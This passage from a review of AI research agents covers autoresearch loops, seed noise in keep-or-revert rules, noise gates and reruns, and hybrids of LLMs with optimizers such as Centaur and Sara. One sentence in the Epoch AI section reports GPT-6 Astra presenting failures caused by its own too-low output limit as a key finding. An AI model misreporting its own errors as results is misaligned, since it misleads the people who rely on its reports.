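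The two leading systems moved far from the starting code, but in only a few directions. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary system, tried the most kinds of program but stayed closest to the starting code, and its results were middling. Going far in one promising direction therefore seems to help more than making many small changes. This also fits the finding by He and colleagues that more varied edits didn't lower the loss further.

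Greedy search stalled on tasks where most edits fail. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with greedy search and opens several branches when progress stops, and it beat all six other agents. They designed it after seeing the first results and tested it on the same benchmark, so it needs testing on new tasks.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured variety on a much larger scale, but without running experiments. They generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields, each from five published papers. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. It was 0.570 between ideas from different language models, so switching models would widen the range only a little.

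The ideas were also closer to the five source papers than later human papers were (0.322 compared with 0.410, where lower means closer). Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the agent had to work from all five papers, while a human paper counted if it cited just one.

The range of ideas an agent proposes depends on the procedure for generating them as well as on the language model. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), an agent develops a proposal over several rounds by editing a graph of concepts from earlier research. The methods it proposed were more novel than those from a single prompt, and its proposals won more head-to-head comparisons than those of other AI methods on two benchmarks in which the ideas are carried out.

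### Good directions that agents drop

Some agents propose a good direction and then fail to follow it up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, and computing credits. They proposed directions much like those in the original papers, but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

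In these two projects, the ideas were available, and the failure was in testing them and deciding what to pursue. But neither project had a single score to improve, so a surrogate of the kind used on autoresearch would have had nothing to predict.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar failure in a loop that did have a score. The agent kept refining the current best architecture even though its brief listed other directions. The paper attributes this to the workflow at least as much as to the agent. The loop kept one working copy, ran one job at a time and used a template with instructions to build on the current best, so any agent following those rules would have looked greedy. This diagnosis is reasonable, but the case study didn't test a different workflow.

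Newer models show both kinds of weakness. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models in the October round could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

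The November round added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, although Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models forecast the results of specific code changes. Asking a model to forecast a defined score may be a better way to get its judgement than asking which piece of work it prefers.

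In another Epoch AI test, agents tried to find a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares their results with those of a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This suggests a shortage of ideas, though the result would have been the same if an agent had thought of a good technique and dropped it after one poor test.

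### What a better chooser could fix

A better way of choosing among ideas could help most when an agent already has several directions to choose from. In the architecture study, an acquisition function might have moved the agent from its current best design to one of the less certain directions in its brief. It could also reduce reliance on first attempts by giving a promising idea a second run after a poor start. For that, the surrogate would need to represent the idea separately from the details of its first implementation, or the bad result would lower its prediction for every later version. *AIM* (2026) describes a similar system, which ranks untested ideas by their promise and generates new directions in a separate step.

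A surrogate can solve the problem of generic parameter values if someone has listed the parameters. An optimizer can then propose new combinations itself, as TPE and CMA-ES did when they beat the confined Qwen agent. For this kind of failure, there is little difference between proposing ideas and choosing among them.

Ranking can't make up for the shortage of original ideas in *Heuresis* or correct a badly designed experiment. If a limit on output length makes good programs fail, a surrogate trained on those results will learn to rank good programs low.

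For autoresearch, the evidence suggests that the largest gains depend more on which ideas the agent proposes than on how it chooses among them. Yu and colleagues' search levelled off early when its feature list couldn't grow, even though it still had a surrogate to choose with. Choosing seems to matter more for the smaller gains between one new mechanism and the next, and for deciding when to leave an exhausted direction. Either limit could explain the idea basins that Cai and colleagues mapped, since an agent may stay in one region because it can't think of anything else or because it undervalues the alternatives.

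The two limits also affect each other, because each choice changes what the agent works on next. In the long plain loop, shrinking the network helped only once the n-gram memory was in place. If the loop had discarded the memory after one unlucky run, the agent might never have had a reason to propose the smaller network, and its log would have looked as if the agent had run out of ideas.

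## Whether kept improvements are real or lucky measurements

The loop decides whether to keep or revert each edit by comparing two single runs, so seed noise can make it keep a useless edit or revert a good one.

Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, such as renaming variables. Every score, including that of the unchanged program, is then an independent draw around the same mean. The loop keeps edit n only if its score is the best of the n + 1 so far. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(n + 1):

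```
expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101 ≈ 4.2
```

Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that have no real effect, and keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far. If the scores differ only by random noise, the first edit has a 50% chance of being kept, the tenth 9% and the hundredth 1%. If the noise is also normally distributed, the best score after 100 edits will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean, although the program is no better than it was at the start.

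The error persists because the plain loop never reruns the incumbent, so every later edit has to beat its lucky score. If that score is 2.5 standard deviations too good, an edit that really improves the program by one standard deviation has only a 7% chance of passing. The useless change also stays in the code, and later edits build on it.

The loop can also keep harmful edits. Suppose an edit makes the program worse by as much as the typical error in a measured gain. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) implies that the loop keeps such an edit 16% of the time and that, when it does, the logged gain averages about half the size of the real loss.

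Most real edits have an effect, usually a bad one, so a real run should keep fewer useless edits than the example suggests. Luck also can't explain all 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept, since an agent that tried 700 useless edits would keep only about six.

### Seed noise in val_bpb

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) has the best measurements of seed noise on autoresearch. Its system has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six run experiments, and three analyse the results and propose new experiments. The agents criticise each other's proposals on a shared forum, keep a list of dead ends and form new teams when progress stops.

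Gao and colleagues retrained five configurations with new seeds and estimated a standard deviation of 0.0007. After one run, the agents reported 0.0010, based on seven pairs of runs. Estimates from so few runs are typically off by about 30%, so the two figures are compatible. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or about 0.0010 using the lower figure.

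The table compares this with the seven improvements that the team kept in one run of 75 experiments.

| Change | Gain in val_bpb | Gain divided by 0.0010 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the batch size | 0.0090 | 9.0 |
| Widening the network from 512 to 768 | 0.0036 | 3.6 |
| Removing one of eight layers | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| Using four steps instead of five inside the Muon optimizer | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| Removing a safety margin in Muon | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
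| Halving the short attention windows | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Halving them again | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

A single comparison is enough to show that the two largest gains are real, but it provides very little evidence about the four smallest. The three largest gains make up 85% of the total, so the run would still have been a success if all the others were luck.

Noise matters more once scores have plateaued. In the long plain loop that Yu and colleagues ran, the last 500 or so experiments improved the best score by 0.0027. If all of those edits had been useless and the starting score neither lucky nor unlucky, luck alone would still have produced an apparent gain of about three standard deviations. That is 0.0021 if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.0007, or about 0.001 if it is only 0.0003 to 0.0004, as the Codex agent's own reruns suggest. Some of the late progress may therefore not be real.

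The noise can be far larger on other machines. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study how to pay people in public contests that work like autoresearch. They trained a small language model on an Apple computer and measured a pooled standard deviation of 0.038, roughly 50 times the H100 figure. When they submitted a program with only a variable name changed, a one-run comparison accepted it 8 times out of 20. At that noise level, the keep-or-revert rule is close to random for gains of ordinary size.

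The amount of noise also depends on the program. Across the training recipes that Zanolini and Le measured, the standard deviation ranged from 0.011 to 0.112. The plain loop is more likely to keep noisy programs because they produce more extreme scores. If the score to beat is two standard deviations better than the current program's true average, a useless edit passes 2% of the time, but one that also doubles the noise passes 16% of the time.

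### The noise gate in AutoScientists

Gao and colleagues call the build-up of lucky programs "champion pollution" and use a gate to prevent it:

```
gain = champion's score − candidate's score
if gain > 2σ:       accept the candidate
if 0 < gain ≤ 2σ:   rerun with a new seed,
                    and accept only if both runs beat the champion
otherwise:          reject
```

Here σ is the seed noise of one run. The system estimates it from the reruns that the gate triggers, so calibration needs no extra experiments.

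The gate is less strict than it looks, because both of the candidate's runs are compared with the same recorded champion score. If that score comes from one ordinary run, a useless edit still passes about a third of the time, compared with half under the plain rule. The gate helps much more when the champion's score is too high by luck. If the score is one standard deviation too good, a useless edit passes 16% of the time under the plain rule and less than 3% with the gate.

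In the 75-experiment run, the gate rejected one edit that the plain rule would have kept, a further shortening of the attention windows. Gao and colleagues tested their system without several of its parts, such as the analysts and the regrouping of teams, but never without the gate, so the gate's own effect on the final score is unknown.

AutoScientists' lead over the plain loop is also uncertain. After 50 experiments from the same starting point, AutoScientists had reached 0.9777 and the plain loop 0.9790. But three repeats of AutoScientists ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, and the plain loop's score falls within that range.

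A second comparison is more favourable to AutoScientists. Both systems started from a program that AutoScientists had already brought to 0.9777. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the plain loop accepted none in 100. One of the seven recalibrated the starting program for noise rather than introducing a new idea. The plain loop may have failed partly because the starting score it had to beat was a lucky measurement, since 100 useless edits judged against an ordinary score would all fail only about 1% of the time. More likely, most of its edits made a well-tuned program worse.

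### What a noise term would do

A surrogate with a noise term treats each score as a true value plus an error. It therefore moves a surprising result part of the way back towards what it expected. For a single edit, Hu and Tang give the standard formula:

```
estimated gain = μ + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured gain − μ)
```

Here μ is the average true effect of the agent's edits, s is the spread of those effects, and e is the standard deviation of the error in a measured gain. An edit is worth keeping if the estimate is above zero.

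On the invented plateau from the previous section, edits worsen val_bpb by 0.002 on average, with a spread of 0.002. If e is 0.0010, the fraction in the formula is 0.8. A measured gain of 0.0010 then shrinks to an estimated gain of 0.0004, and an edit with a measured gain below the break-even point of 0.0005 is more likely than not to be a loss. With the noise measured on the Apple computer, the break-even point would be above 1.4 bits per byte, so no single run could show a believable gain large enough to justify keeping an edit.

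A Gaussian process can also pool results from similar programs. Renaming a variable changes none of a program's features, so the Gaussian process would treat the 101 runs in the worked example as repeated measurements of one program. It would estimate that program's mean score to within a tenth of the seed noise, which would show that the best score was luck. The loop would then have to compare new edits with the predicted mean instead of the best score on record.

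The same pooling can make a real improvement look like noise if none of the surrogate's features describe the edit. None of these studies tests such a surrogate against simple reruns on autoresearch.

### Stricter rules over a whole run

Hu and Tang tested the shrinkage formula as an acceptance rule, though not on model training. In their loops, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. The noise came from scoring each instruction on a small set of questions, which the loop reused throughout the run. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the greedy rule kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured real progress on a separate set of 600 questions.

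The main experiment, planned in advance, covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. When the greedy loop used 16 questions for selection, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve the final result. With 16 questions, the rule based on shrinkage ended 2.1 points below greedy (standard error 1.1). A rule that chose a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy (standard error 1.2). On question classification, an ordinary significance test lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one because it rejected many real improvements.

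Hu and Tang suggest that "lock-in" may partly explain this. An incumbent with a lucky score sets the bar too high for later edits, which makes the greedy rule stricter in practice. Their data are consistent with this: with 16 questions, the measured gains of edits accepted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, while a model that assumes fresh questions predicted 9.7. But the experiment doesn't isolate lock-in as the cause, and it's unclear how many real improvements the high bar blocked, since few of the later rewrites were any better.

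*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* by Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) is closer to autoresearch because its loop trains models, although they are small classifiers, not neural language models. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest type from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same evaluation set. Sun and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 seeds and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples.

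| Acceptance rule, 2,000 evaluation examples | Changes kept per run | Kept changes with no real gain, all 30 runs | Final real gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Significance test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Test corrected evenly for all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Sun and colleagues propose a rule called REUSE. The agent sees only whether each change was accepted, never the score, so it can't fit its next proposals closely to the evaluation set. REUSE also limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, by accounting for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have led to the current comparison and requiring stronger evidence as the run goes on.

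About 19% of the changes that the greedy rule kept brought no real gain, yet its final result matched REUSE's. Its mistakes evidently did little harm, and it could also keep small real gains that REUSE rejected. A strict rule is therefore useful when someone needs to know which changes work, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better program.

The method would be hard to use on autoresearch. It compares two programs on each of thousands of examples, but seed noise affects a whole training run at once, so a long validation text doesn't average it away. Testing with new seeds also wouldn't show whether an agent had fitted its program to the one fixed slice of validation text, so that check would need fresh text.

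### The ratchet in an industrial system

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the same problem in a working product. The AutoLR system improves the recommendation models of DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. Agents propose changes and write the code, and a fixed program decides what to keep. The records cover 1,586 completed evaluations.

A change that passed a fixed threshold in one run became part of the code for all later experiments. The controller had an option to raise the threshold to match measured noise, but it was switched off. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "KEEP ratchet", because lucky results can add up to a record that only improves.

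The system kept about 4% to 5% of the changes it evaluated, or roughly 70 in all. The records contain too few repeated runs to estimate how many of these only looked better by chance. Nine releases improved results with real users, so the system found some genuine improvements. But engineers chose which candidates to release, and the records don't fully link those releases to the earlier experiments.

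Zhang and colleagues recommend confirming a change with another run before it becomes the new base, and keeping no changes until the noise is known. They haven't tested either safeguard. AutoLR already has a milder option, which stores a promising candidate without building on it.

### A better average with worse parts

A change can produce a real average improvement but do too much harm in some cases to be worth keeping. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions everywhere would make them more accurate there but less accurate in places that do burn, such as boreal forest.

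The agent produced two serious candidates in one run, with overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767 (higher is better), a difference within the noise. In the boreal regions, the higher-scoring candidate lost 0.086, while the other lost only 0.004. A separate language model reviewed the regional results outside the agent's session, rejected the higher-scoring candidate and accepted the other.

This is one clear example and doesn't show how often such cases occur. But more seeds would not have solved the problem, since they only make the average more precise. A surrogate fitted to the overall score would also miss it. The loop needs separate scores for the parts that matter and a rule for using them. AutoLR's rule rejects a candidate if a protected measure falls too far, whatever its main score. In principle, val_bpb could hide a similar trade-off, because it averages over all kinds of text.

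### What reruns can do, and what they cost

Repeating runs with different seeds handles much of the noise problem without a surrogate. In Jain and Linares's *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an agent tunes the training of neural networks that steer spacecraft and judges each change by a single run. After the search, an audit measures the seed noise for that task, retrains the best configuration with new seeds, and removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. On both tasks, a rendezvous and a docking manoeuvre, the final result beat the baseline by many standard deviations of seed noise. The audit can remove useless edits, but it can't recover good ideas that the search rejected because an earlier lucky run had set the score to beat too high.

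Zanolini and Le prove that, under normal noise, the run that got a change accepted overstates the change's gain on average, however high the threshold. In their simulated contest, those runs showed more than twice the real progress. They recommend measuring every accepted change again on fresh runs. But if the loop reran only the incumbent before each comparison and kept any better score, it would accept half of all useless edits, because the incumbent's lucky score would no longer block them. The candidate has to be rerun too, or has to win by a clear margin.

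Rerunning only the edits that look like improvements takes little compute, since most edits fail on their first run. Measuring a small gain properly takes much more. The table shows how many five-minute runs each program needs for a gain to equal two standard errors. Even then, a real gain of that size would pass a two-standard-error test only half the time.

| True gain in val_bpb | Runs of each program, seed noise 0.0007 | Runs of each program, seed noise 0.0010 |
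|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.0005 | 16 | 32 |

The agent can complete about 100 runs in a night. With the lower noise figure, checking one gain of 0.0005 takes 32 of those runs across both programs, leaving fewer for testing new ideas. Early in a search, when gains are several times larger, the compute is better used to test new edits. With the noise measured on the Apple computer, checking a gain of 0.001 would take about 23,000 runs, or 80 days.

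Checking the whole night's progress takes far less compute than checking each edit. Running the original and final programs four times each takes 40 minutes and measures the total gain with a standard error of about 0.0005. Hu and Tang tried a similar check in their loops, scoring the first instruction and a late one on 64 unused questions. This used a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

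## Giving the agent an optimizer to consult, or teaching it to predict

Reruns can show whether an edit really worked, but they don't help the agent choose the next one. Coding agents can draw on broad knowledge of neural network training but often keep poor track of numbers, and classical optimizers have the opposite strengths. Several groups have therefore combined the two. Others have left the optimizer out and tried to improve the agent's own choices, either by training it on past experiments or by having a second agent rewrite its search rules.

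### Centaur: an LLM that can override CMA-ES

Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur for their benchmark of 14 settings, in which the confined agent barely improved on Karpathy's values. CMA-ES runs the search, and an LLM steps in on about 30% of the trials:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    CMA-ES draws a candidate from its search distribution
    with probability 0.3:
        show the LLM this candidate, the distribution's mean,
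            step size and covariance, the 5 best configurations
            and the last 20 trials
        the LLM keeps the candidate or replaces it
    train for five minutes with the chosen settings
    CMA-ES updates its distribution, whoever chose the settings
```

They picked CMA-ES because its state is easy for an LLM to read. The state of TPE or a Gaussian process would be much harder to put into a prompt.

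The 27B Qwen model overrode the CMA-ES candidate every time, and the 0.8B model did so 95% of the time. In practice the two methods alternate, and the LLM doesn't really select the cases where CMA-ES needs help.

In trial 136 of one run, the LLM changed four settings:

| Setting | CMA-ES | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention windows | All long | All short |
| Sequences per pass | 61 | 64 |
| Tokens per update | 133,143 | 131,072 |
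| Learning rate for scalar parameters | 0.208 | 0.3 |

The LLM's version scored 0.9837, the best of the run up to that point. Short windows save memory, and CMA-ES has no natural way to learn about a choice between named patterns. The two batch sizes also let each update take a single pass, since 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens contain exactly 131,072 tokens. But nobody trained the candidate the LLM replaced, so we can't tell how much the override helped or which of the four changes mattered.

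| Method | Best val_bpb, mean of 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES alone | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| TPE alone | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 | 0.0013 |
| Centaur, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Centaur with a 0.8B model leads TPE by only 0.0002, which is far too small to support the abstract's claim that a model of that size is enough to outperform every classical method. Even the 27B version leads CMA-ES by only about one standard error. The small models seem to prevent bad runs. CMA-ES alone varied much more from run to run, although its best run beat all three of Centaur's runs with the 27B model.

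The result with Opus 4.6 is stronger. Opus 4.6 with an optimizer did about two standard errors better than CMA-ES or TPE alone, and 1.8 standard errors better than Opus 4.6 editing the code without an optimizer. With three runs each, this is decent but not conclusive evidence that the combination beats either part alone.

It's also unclear what the LLM contributes. In the run with the override above, the LLM chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, slightly less than its share. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that it complements CMA-ES. A useful control would let the LLM see the past trials but not the state of CMA-ES, because the shared state is supposed to be Centaur's main advantage. Their ablation varies only how often the LLM steps in:

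| Share of trials given to the LLM | Qwen 0.8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

Each figure is an average of two runs, or three at 30%. The scores show no clear pattern between 10% and 50%, and the 27B model did best at 50%. At 80% its score worsened to 0.9902, nearly the same as with no optimizer (0.9904).

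CMA-ES still chose one trial in five in that version, about as many as in a short search, yet it barely helped. A likely reason is that it also learns from the LLM's trials. On its own, this LLM mostly submitted near-copies of the best configuration. If four-fifths of the trials are near-copies, the search distribution will probably shrink around them, and CMA-ES will propose near-copies too. Ferreira and colleagues didn't vary the share of trials given to Opus 4.6, which might be able to take over more of the search.

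### Sara: an agent in charge of a Gaussian process

In Centaur, the LLM can read the optimizer's state but can't query the optimizer. In July 2026, Brunzema and colleagues at Meta reversed the roles with Sara, an agent that runs the search and can query a Gaussian process through a set of commands called lenz.

Before each experiment, Sara can request candidates from lenz, either from anywhere in the search space or from near the best configuration so far. Sara can also write its own candidates and request their predicted scores or acquisition values. If the search seems to be going wrong, it can narrow the allowed ranges, switch to another acquisition function or change the objective. These requests use no training runs, and lenz keeps all earlier results when the set-up changes. Sara then decides what to run, and may ignore the Gaussian process entirely.

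One command reports how well the Gaussian process predicts past results that were left out when fitting it. This helps Sara decide whether to trust the model, although the command checks only the predicted scores, not the width of the error bars. Sara used the command in every run for which Brunzema and colleagues published a full record.

The agent needed firm instructions to make its own decisions. Without them, it sometimes accepted whatever the Gaussian process suggested, which is ordinary Bayesian optimization with an LLM added. It also tended to use its first runs on evenly spread points even when it already had a good idea to test.

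Brunzema and colleagues tested Sara on three kinds of problem. The first kind was standard mathematical test functions, disguised by renaming the settings and moving the best point. No method received a description of these tasks. The second kind, from LCBench, was choosing seven settings for a simple neural network. The third kind was simulated chemical reactions with six settings. For LCBench and the reactions, every method that used an LLM received the same written description.

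The table shows the median over ten runs of the remaining gap to the best possible result, so lower is better. Sobol, the simplest baseline, spreads its points evenly with some randomness. Ax is ordinary Bayesian optimization without an LLM, while LLAMBO and Centaur used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Problem | Runs allowed | Sobol | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
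| Hartmann, 6 settings | 100 | 1.22 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley, 20 settings | 200 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| LCBench, Airlines | 80 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| LCBench, Covertype | 80 | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| LCBench, Dionis | 80 | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |
| Heck reaction | 40 | 64.3 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
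| Buchwald reaction | 40 | 80.7 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grignard reaction | 40 | 75.8 | 7.0 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

On the disguised functions, Sara with Opus 4.8 did about as well as Ax, while LLAMBO and Centaur did much worse. An agent with no useful knowledge therefore lost little by making the decisions itself, as long as it could consult the Gaussian process.

The combination helped most clearly on the reactions. Sara used some knowledge of chemistry to start near good conditions, and it ended closer to the best yield than Ax did. But these problems suited an LLM, because Brunzema and colleagues wrote the formulas so that each reaction works best under conditions like those in real chemistry. A model trained on textbooks can guess such conditions from the reaction's name.

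Centaur also did badly on LCBench, where even Sobol beat it on two of the three datasets. CMA-ES chooses Centaur's first ten trials alone, so the LLM's knowledge goes unused early in the search, which matters more when only 80 runs are available. Centaur's good result on autoresearch came from searches of more than 300 trials that started from Karpathy's already sensible values.

### When prior knowledge is strong

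With Opus 4.8, Sara, LLAMBO and Ax reached nearly the same accuracy on two LCBench datasets, finishing within 0.1 percentage points of one another on Airlines and 0.25 on Covertype. On Dionis, Ax and Sara were still close, but LLAMBO was about two points behind.

Unlike Ax, LLAMBO has a description of the task and no Gaussian process. A surrogate adds little when an LLM can already suggest roughly the right settings, but with enough runs it can make up for a lack of prior knowledge. The LLM's knowledge mainly saved time, because Sara and LLAMBO had good settings within the first few runs, while Ax had to search for them. That saving could matter a great deal for Amazon's 15-hour experiments, but much less for 80 five-minute runs.

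The early lead might not require an LLM. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared methods with equal budgets on tabular data and found that the early lead came from a default configuration, not from the LLM. Ax began with five evenly spread points, so starting it from default values might have removed much of its disadvantage. On autoresearch, every method starts from Karpathy's program, which is already a good default.

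LCBench is probably closer to autoresearch than the reactions or the disguised functions are, because LLMs have read so much about training networks. But it is still only a rough guide, because its scores come from a statistical model fitted to earlier training runs and the agent can't add to the seven settings. Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge that Sara can't search over code edits.

### The same agent without the surrogate

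Unlike LLAMBO, Sara has a Gaussian process and is an agent that can reason over many turns and run code. To separate the effects of these two differences, Brunzema and colleagues hid the Gaussian process from Sara but left the instructions, the record of past trials and a command line where it could write its own programs.

With lenz hidden, the agent still beat LLAMBO and Centaur. On LCBench and the reactions, it ended about level with the full system and converged faster on two of the problems. Sara's large lead over LLAMBO on the reactions therefore came mostly from how the agent worked rather than from the surrogate. The agent often improved one setting at a time, which works well on these reactions because their settings have largely independent effects. On some other problems it fitted simple curves to its results or built its own Gaussian process, so it sometimes used a surrogate even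 without lenz.

The full system was more reliable on the Hartmann and Ackley functions, where the settings interact. Although the functions were disguised, the agent without the Gaussian process identified Ackley in all ten runs and Hartmann in four of ten, and then used what it knew about the function's shape.

Brunzema and colleagues therefore generated new random functions that no LLM could have seen. The full system was clearly better on these at every size, from 4 to 16 settings. However, they drew the functions from a Gaussian process, so the surrogate's assumptions were nearly correct. A real training program won't fit those assumptions as well. The test shows that a surrogate helps an agent in the most favourable case, when the surrogate's assumptions fit and the agent knows nothing about the function.

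Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They gave their agent with Python an extra tool that suggests configurations from a Gaussian process.

| Task | Gaussian process alone | Agent | Agent with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function f02 | 0.551 | 0.629 | 0.643 |
| Test function f15 | 0.506 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| Model tuning, breast cancer data | 0.268 | 0.571 | 0.538 |
| Model tuning, diabetes data | 0.478 | 0.627 | 0.583 |
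| Database, PostgreSQL | 0.395 | 0.503 | 0.680 |
| Database, Sysbench | 0.508 | 0.460 | 0.315 |
| Chip layout, Adaptec1 | 0.471 | 0.768 | 0.724 |
| Chip layout, Bigblue1 | 0.474 | 0.709 | 0.556 |
| Average | 0.457 | 0.589 | 0.574 |

Higher is better. The tool helped on both test functions, where the names of the settings mean nothing, and on one database. On the other five tasks, including both model-tuning tasks, the agent did better without it. The difference in the averages is small, but these results, like Brunzema and colleagues', give no sign that a ready-made Gaussian process helps a capable agent tune a model. Chen and colleagues also found that a numerical optimizer could sometimes take over a search the agent had started and continue it well.

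Results in automated chemistry are also mixed. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes Óptima, a system for sharing one optimizer between agents and laboratories, reviews this work and concludes that LLMs and Bayesian optimization complement each other. But it also cites a study in which an LLM alone matched or beat the combination in some settings.

### Whether a stronger model still needs the optimizer

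Brunzema and colleagues also tested Sara with three Claude models. Results on the ten-setting Ackley function were clearly worse with the smaller Haiku 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, but the three models performed more similarly on LCBench and the reactions. Making a good starting guess evidently takes less skill than knowing when to query a Gaussian process and how to use its output.

Sara also worked well with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ended ahead of Opus 4.8 on 11 of the 12 single-objective problems. GPT-5.5 used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens, partly because it consulted lenz more often, while Opus tended to stop earlier. These differences might explain some of GPT-5.5's lead.

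The amount of extended reasoning made little difference when Brunzema and colleagues compared four levels, from none to high, on three problems. On the Heck reaction, the agent started better with extended reasoning switched off, perhaps because longer reasoning led it to doubt a good first guess. But Sara's instructions require a written reason before every run, so even the lowest level included some reasoning.

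A weak model therefore seems to gain more from a system like Centaur, where the optimizer does most of the searching, than from tools it has to use well. A strong model can use the tools but hardly needs them on familiar tuning tasks. The main evidence against this is that Opus 4.6, a strong model, seemed to gain from CMA-ES in Centaur on a familiar kind of task. However, it worked without tools and answered with one configuration at a time. Nobody has yet tried Sara or a newer agent on the same 14 settings.

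### Learning from small experiments

An agent could also learn to make better choices before the search starts. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on the results of experiments that needed little compute, to choose good settings for experiments too large to repeat often. The four tasks were choosing a network's architecture, the learning rate and batch size for pretraining, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data.

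During training, the agent sees the best configurations from smaller experiments and has to configure a medium-sized one. During testing, it sees the best medium-sized results and has to configure a large one. The agent gets results within seconds because the system looks them up from experiments that people have already run.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent makes 20 attempts at each problem, and the attempts that reach the best configuration become examples for it to imitate. If all 20 fail, the system shows an LLM the best configuration and has it write a continuation that ends there, so in these cases the agent learns from reasoning written with the answer already known. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for good scores across all its trials and penalises repeated or invalid configurations.

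One example is a model with 537 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The untrained agent reasoned that more tokens call for a higher learning rate and chose 0.0055. The trained agent also considered the model's size and chose 0.00195, which lowered the loss by 0.67%.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.247 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 |
| Imitation only | 0.144 |
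| Both | 0.035 |

Regret here is 0 for the best known configuration and 1 for the worst. Guo and colleagues allowed one to five trials and averaged three runs. Their trained models also beat GPT-5, o4-mini and a Gemini model, which did not have this training and are all now old.

The agent only had to recognise a good configuration among a small number of options, rather than invent one. Reinforcement learning had just 18 possible combinations, so five different trials covered more than a quarter of them. The published prompts offer 20 ready-made options for architecture and 16 for data mixture. Guo and colleagues also estimate that their method would reduce compute 3.6-fold over 30 tasks, but they extrapolated this from far fewer test tasks.

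The prompt tells the agent to draft five configurations, estimate each one's score and run the most promising. These predicted scores are value estimates, but the training rewards only the actual scores. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the estimates became more accurate, so the agent may have learned to choose better configurations without getting better at predicting their scores.

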